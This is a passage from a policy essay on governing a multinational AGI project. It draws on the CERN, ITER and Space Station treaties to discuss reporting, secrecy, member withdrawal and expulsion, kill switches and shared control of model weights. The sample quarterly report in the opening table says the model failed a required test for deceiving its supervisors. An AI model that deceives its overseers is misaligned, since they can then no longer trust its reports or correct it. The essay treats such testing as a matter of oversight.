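| Capability results | The newest model completed 71% of the auditors' private tasks on one try and 48% on all four tries. Last quarter: 66% and 45%. Computing cost per try: €3, unchanged. |
| Safety results | The model passed six of nine required tests. It failed two, including the one for deceiving its supervisors. One test is not ready. |
| Incidents | Monitors checked 60% of activity and found 14 incidents, one of them serious. Last quarter: 60% and 11. |
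| Spending | €4.1 billion so far, for work budgeted at €3.6 billion. Forecast total: €11.4 billion. Original baseline: €10 billion. |
| Forecast dates | Next model ready for the safety board: 20% chance by March, 50% by July, 80% by next January. A year ago, the forecast was 80% by March. |
| Dissenting opinions | Two of the nine safety board members think the deception test is too easy. The director disagrees and will reply in writing by 1 May. |

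A reader could see in a minute that the project is getting more capable, is over budget and late, and has a model that failed an important safety test. The reader might also ask why the consistency score has improved more slowly than the score on single tries.

The director could draft the page, but the auditors should choose the tests and be free to correct the figures. The dissenters should write their own entry, with a word limit but no editing by management. If nobody disagrees, the page should record that, because several quarters without dissent about a project this difficult would be suspicious.

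A one-page report can't replace the detailed records. NASA's leaders misread a simple red warning about the Webb telescope, so each member would need at least a few analysts who could investigate the numbers. Small members could share a team.

### What would have to stay secret?

An AGI project couldn't publish all the evidence behind this page. Criminals might learn from test results which cyberattacks or weapons the model could help with. An incident description might reveal a way around the project's security, and detailed spending figures could reveal to rivals where the project keeps its chips or how it trains its models. The totals, the forecast dates and the number of failed safety tests would usually be much safer to publish. The dissenters could put any sensitive evidence in a secret annex.

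Managers should not decide alone what to keep secret, because they would be tempted to classify embarrassing results as dangerous ones. A small panel appointed by the members could decide instead, and its restrictions could expire after two years unless it renewed them. If the panel removes an entry, the page should show that something is missing and which part it came from.

At least three groups should still be able to inspect the restricted material. The project's auditors and its safety regulator would need all of it, including the raw test results. Each member government should also have a few officials with security clearance who could read the full report and question the staff who wrote it. Otherwise, a member such as New Zealand would have to trust American officials' account of a project it partly owned. Parliaments could question their own country's officials in closed session,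 as some already do with their intelligence agencies.

More readers make a leak more likely, so the inspectors could work at the project's sites and take no copies away. They could choose tests and watch the project's staff run them. This would let them check the results without access to the model weights, so they couldn't steal the model.

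## How can a member leave, and how can the whole project be stopped?

A member can withdraw from a joint project, the other members can expel it, or the members can agree to end the whole project. CERN's treaty has rules for all three. ITER's has none for expulsion, and the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has no article on withdrawal.

| | A member leaves | The others remove a member | The project ends |
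|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Allowed since 1961; takes effect at the end of the next financial year | Two-thirds of all members can do it if a country fails to meet its obligations | By agreement, or automatically with fewer than five members |
| ITER | Allowed since October 2017, except for Europe, the host; same notice as CERN | No rule | By agreement of all seven, or in 2042 unless all of them extend it |
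| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | No rule | No rule | No rule, but permanent arrangements must follow within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |

### Leaving

The United States left ITER in 1998, when the project was still a design and its expected cost had passed $8 billion. According to AIP's *U.S. May Consider Rejoining ITER* (2002), Congress cut the annual American budget for ITER from more than $50 million to $12.2 million, which was meant for finishing current work and closing the effort down. Congress also forbade the Energy Department to extend the agreement with the other partners unless the responsible committees consented in writing.

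The others carried on with a cheaper design, expected to cost about $5 billion. In January 2003 the United States rejoined the negotiations. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) says the United States had left over cost and management, and notes that the project had since been through a major restructuring. The United States lost little by its absence, since the partners hadn't yet chosen a site and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2003) left the size of the American contribution open to negotiation.

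The partners were looking for savings in 1998 anyway, so they might have redesigned the reactor and lowered its price even without the walkout. Leaving was easy mainly because the agreement was about to expire and nobody had started building.

Leaving is much harder under the treaty that the members signed in 2006. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* allows no withdrawals for the first ten years and never allows the host to leave. It took effect on 24 October 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), so no member could give notice until October 2017. A member that leaves during construction still owes its full share of the construction cost. One that leaves after the reactor starts running must also help pay to dismantle it. If the United States left during construction, it would mainly avoid its 13% share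 of the operating costs.

Some senators wanted to leave anyway. *Senate Panel Threatens US ITER Participation* (2014) quotes a draft committee report that directed the Energy Department to work on withdrawing, more than three years before the treaty allowed it. *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (Kramer, 2016) reports that Senator Lamar Alexander wrote the same order into three annual spending bills. House negotiators had got the money restored in each of the previous two years. *DOE Recommends US Stay in ITER* (Ambrose, 2016) reports that the Energy Department recommended staying through fiscal year 2018 and then reconsidering.

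In the meantime, the United States sent no cash to support the French site in fiscal years 2016 or 2017 and owed $65 million for the two years, AIP reported. The other members had no easy way to collect, because the ITER agreement provides for consultation and mediation but allows arbitration only if both sides agree. So a member that can't leave can stop paying and keep its seat on the council, which may be worse for its partners than an orderly departure.

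Two countries have left CERN. Yugoslavia announced its withdrawal in 1961, the first year the treaty allowed it. Spain announced its own in 1968 and rejoined in 1983. CERN's Convention has no special terms for returning members, so like any new applicant they need the unanimous consent of the other members and have to contribute to equipment those members have already paid for. A country that leaves during a difficult period can therefore return, unless a single member objects.

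Britain lost its place in ITER, without giving notice, when Brexit took it out of Euratom, the European nuclear community. It had belonged to ITER only through Euratom, and the ITER agreement covers only Euratom's territory and a few associated countries, such as Switzerland. British law now marks the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 March 2007 establishing the European Joint Undertaking* (2007), which created Europe's ITER agency, as revoked. In 2023 the British government decided to fund its own fusion programme rather than rejoin the European one. Forethought would let the EU join an AGI project as a bloc. A country that belonged only through the EU would then lose its membership if it left the EU, even if it wanted to stay in the project.

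The International Space Station has the most practical exit clause. Its treaty lets any partner leave on one year's notice (JAXA, *Article 28 Withdrawal*, 1998). A special rule covers Canada, which supplied the station's robotic arm, because the treaty calls its contribution essential. If Canada leaves, it must quickly hand over any hardware, software, drawings and spare parts the United States requests to keep the Canadian equipment working. The United States must pay "adequate compensation" for what it takes over. The two governments could argue for years about what is adequate, but the station would keep running meanwhile.

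### Removing a member

CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 without expelling it, since Russia was an observer and not a member. Russian institutes took part under a five-year agreement. CERN (2023) explains that such agreements renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire. In December 2023 the Council decided to let Russia's agreement lapse on 30 November 2024.

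That was 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine. *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024) describes how CERN used the time to limit the damage. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked there. Roughly 90 found posts with European or American institutions and could stay, and about 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to their data for another year. Teams passed on the Russians' tasks and know-how to other institutions. CERN and its partners also had to replace promised equipment worth 50 million francs and cover 2.3 million francs a year in running costs.

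The break was also incomplete, because CERN's separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international body near Moscow, remains in force. Several hundred of the scientists came from the institute. Critics pointed out that Russia supplies nearly 80% of its budget.

An AGI project could not take 33 months to exclude a country. CERN publishes its results, so a Russian physicist who stayed until November 2024 was not much of a security risk, but an engineer with access to a frontier model would be. The project's regulator or a small group of members would need the power to suspend a member's access within hours, and the project would need a slower procedure for deciding whether to expel the country. CERN did roughly this with Russia, suspending the country's observer status two weeks after the invasion and leaving the larger decision until later.

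Without an expulsion article, members must rely on general treaty law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can end a treaty with a country that has seriously broken it, but only if they all agree, so a single ally of the offender could block the expulsion. A two-thirds rule like CERN's would be better, provided the accused country can't vote and the majority has to prove a specific breach to a tribunal. Otherwise, the majority could expel a member for objecting too often on safety grounds.

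The other founders could not really expel the United States from a project that has half its computing power on American soil, and if they voted to do so, they would in effect be withdrawing from the project themselves.

### Ending the project

Congress could cancel the Super Collider by itself, but ending a treaty organisation usually takes every member's consent. ITER's members can end their agreement at any time if they all agree. Otherwise it lasts 35 years, until October 2042, with the last five years reserved for shutting the reactor down unless France agrees to a shorter period. Under the current plan, ITER will reach full fusion operation only in 2039, two years after the shutdown is supposed to begin.

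The members will therefore need to extend the agreement, which they can do for at most ten years in total. They must decide unanimously by October 2036. By refusing, any member, including Russia or the United States, could end ITER before it achieves its purpose. It could also ask for something in return for agreeing.

Members may also owe money when a project ends or when they leave it. If members dissolve CERN, its host state has to wind it up, and the remaining members cover any deficit. This gives members a reason to leave early if they expect CERN to be dissolved. The deficit could be large because CERN has promised its staff pensions and health insurance for life. CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners* puts these liabilities at about 7 billion francs for pensions and 3 billion for health insurance. If a country that pays 10% of the budget had to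 cover 10% of them when it left, it would owe about a billion francs. The Convention's withdrawal article doesn't mention such a charge, but CERN's management set out its view of what departing members owe in *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal* (2012).

If an international project were the only legal developer of AGI, the biggest worry in closing it would not be money but restarting the race it was supposed to prevent. Closing a physics laboratory like CERN doesn't carry this risk. Each member of the AGI project would leave with trained staff and a fair idea of how to build AGI, so the new race could have more competitors.

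### When does a threat to leave work?

Whether a member can credibly threaten to leave depends on what it would gain and lose by leaving. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a country if the project keeps its safety rules and 2 if it breaks them. The country could get 5 from an alternative, such as working with a smaller group of allies. Leaving would also mean debts, lost trade or lost access to chips.

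| Outside option | Cost of leaving | Value of leaving | If the rules are kept (10) | If the rules are broken (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | Stays | Leaves |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Stays | Stays |
| 12, with the model weights | 1 | 11 | Leaves | Leaves |
| 12, with the model weights | 4 | 8 | Stays | Leaves |

The members of a well-designed project would be in the first row, where a country stays if the others keep their promises and leaves if they don't. In the second row, the country complains but stays, so the others can safely ignore it. In the third, it leaves even though everyone has behaved well, because it can take the product with it. The threat to leave works when leaving is worth more than 2 but less than 10. Leaving can therefore be too easy as well as too hard, and the right penalty depends on what the country can take. The fourth row shows that a higher penalty would bring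 the value of leaving back into that range, if anyone could enforce it against a government that already had the weights.

A threat to leave also won't deter the other members if they would gain more from breaking the rules than they would lose from the departure. New Zealand would have little influence by itself in Intelsat for AGI, whereas the Netherlands, whose companies make essential chip-making machines, would have plenty. The smaller founders could agree beforehand to leave together if the project broke certain rules.

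A more serious problem with relying on exit for safety is that a country that leaves a reckless AGI project can still be harmed by what the project builds. A country that leaves CERN over its budget, by contrast, no longer has to worry about the budget. The danger that makes a member want to leave an AGI project also makes its outside option worth less. If the option fell from 5 to 3 when the project became dangerous, and leaving meant a loss of 1, the member would end up with 2, no better than staying. Exit is a reasonable defence against unfair contracts or broken promises about profits, but members need a way to stop the work to protect themselves against a catastrophe.

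### Exit from Intelsat for AGI

The draft treaty has no withdrawal article, so members might not be able to leave lawfully. Under the Vienna Convention, parties to such a treaty have no right to withdraw unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right. A government that wanted to leave would leave anyway, but its former partners could call its departure illegal and punish it.

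They would also control what a member loses by leaving, because the project would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a former member was still "in good standing". The United States could in some cases reach two-thirds alone, so a country that left over a dispute with the United States might need US approval to keep its standing. An independent tribunal should decide instead, using the draft's own tests of whether the country has trained a model above the limit without permission or attacked a member.

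The date for replacing the treaty is not a real way out either, since the draft doesn't say what happens if the members fail to agree on a successor. Intelsat's negotiators had to consider members leaving when a permanent organisation replaced the interim one. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) lists among its topics the money, patents and data due to interim members that did not join the permanent organisation.

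What a departing member could keep depends on the asset:

- **Weights.** To divide them among the nine founders, the project could use Shamir's secret sharing, which splits an encryption key so that any six pieces rebuild it and five reveal nothing. A single departing founder would therefore have nothing it could use. But if four left with their pieces, the other five could no longer open the stored weights. The project should issue new pieces whenever a founder leaves and delete every copy that the old ones can open.
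- **Knowledge.** Intelsat shared all its technical information with its members, as Forethought notes, and at ITER members grant each other irrevocable licences for publicly funded fusion research. An AGI project could share far less, but it can't make researchers forget how they trained a model. Since better methods now let a modest data centre train a strong one, this may be worth more than the weights.
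- **Staff.** Governments could recall engineers they had lent. The project could offer them permanent jobs, much as colleagues at CERN helped Russian scientists find new employers, though a government may have ways to press its citizens to return.
- **Chips.** A host country would physically control those on its territory. A rule like Canada's on the Space Station could let the project keep using them, or buy them at a price set in advance.

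This design restrains the United States least, although the safeguards are mainly meant for it. Encryption protects stored weights, but computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's computers would be in America. If the United States took over those data centres while a model was running, it might obtain a complete copy without the other members' pieces of the key. It would also have the AI companies and probably most of the researchers. New Zealand would be in the second row of the table and the United States in the third.

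The treaty text puts half of the computing power on American territory and half in "a Founding Member country or countries", which could also mean the United States. The negotiators should close this gap by writing "other founding members".

### Does a kill switch invite blackmail or seizure?

Kill switches give the smaller founders the power to stop a dangerous project while they are still in it, which the right to leave does not. Forethought doesn't specify whether one government could use the switches on its own.

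If any one government could shut down the project alone, accidents and abuse would be likely. Suppose each government has a 2% chance in any year of using its shutdown switch wrongly, because of a false alarm, a hacked system or a quarrel about something else. With nine governments acting independently, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17% a year, and 60% over five years. If a shutdown required any two governments to act together, the risk would fall to about 1% a year at most, and two of the eight smaller founders could still stop an American takeover.

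Blackmail becomes more tempting as the project becomes more useful. Once hospitals and power grids depend on its models, a government that can shut the models off could demand a factory or a trade deal in return for leaving them on. The threat is less believable if the government's own hospitals would suffer too, but the other members might give in rather than risk a shutdown.

Seizure is harder to prevent. A switch that cuts the electricity does little once soldiers control the building, because they can turn the power back on. They couldn't undo a switch that destroys the chips, but triggering it by mistake could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Either kind is also dangerous in a crisis, because it gives both sides a reason to act first. If Washington expects its partners to use their switches, it will want to disable them, and if the partners expect that, they will want to use them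 before it can.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept such switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This limits blackmail, but it also protects the other founders less, because the United States would keep all of its own chips.

The chips could also have a lock that stops them unless six of the nine founders sign a new digital permit each week. Soldiers who seized a data centre could then use it for at most a week, unless they found a way round the lock. Four founders could shut the project down by refusing to sign, so the treaty would need a quick appeal to the safety regulator. The lock would also have to withstand engineers from the country that designs most of the world's AI chips, which is uncertain.

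### Making exit affordable but not profitable

CERN's treaty contains a good model for committing in stages. The Council can set a minimum period for taking part in a programme and a limit on the programme's spending in that time. It can't change either one afterwards if a participating country votes against the change. When the period ends, a country can leave the programme and remain a member of CERN, as long as it still takes part in at least one of the basic programmes. An AGI project could treat each large training run this way. A member might commit to one run for 18 months and €5 billion, then decline the next and stay on for the safety research. Managers would plan with less certainty, but no government would be bound by one decision for a decade, as ITER's members were.

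Under escrow, each member deposits something valuable with a neutral party before the project starts. A member that left would get its deposit back once inspectors confirmed that it had kept no weights and owed no money. The deposit therefore penalizes only a country that takes the product. In the example, an honest leaver would still lose 1, while a country that kept the weights would also lose its deposit, and would do better to stay if the deposit was worth more than 1. However, no deposit is likely to be large enough to deter a government that expects the weights to make it the dominant power in the world.

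Some duties have to outlast membership. ITER's duties for former members are mostly financial, which makes leaving expensive but doesn't protect anyone's safety. An AGI project should put more weight on secrecy, the return of equipment and a right to inspect the former member's large data centres for perhaps five years. Members should also agree in advance to arbitrate disputes, because a former member has little reason to agree to it later.

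An end date can make leaving much less hostile. The United States in 1998 and CERN in 2024 ended relationships by letting an agreement lapse, which is easier than denouncing a treaty. An AGI treaty could expire every three years unless two-thirds of its founders voted to renew it, with any member free to leave at that point. The treaty must also specify who gets what if the vote fails. Otherwise the United States could let it expire just after a breakthrough and keep whatever was in its data centres. A safer default would keep the weights sealed and halt new training until the members agreed on a successor or inspectors watched the copies being deleted. Even then, the inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

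EFAI, the new European laboratory, needs only a simple version of these rules. Its research will be open, so a country that left would take few secrets, but it could withdraw its public computers. EU law leaves the exit terms of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium largely to its own statutes, which must cover membership changes, the consortium's duration and how to wind it up. EFAI's consortium doesn't exist yet, so its founders can still choose the terms. The private funding and computing time that the Élysée announced cover five years, so the fifth year would be a natural time for a renewal vote. The statutes could also require a country that leaves earlier to keep supplying the computing time it promised for experiments already under way.
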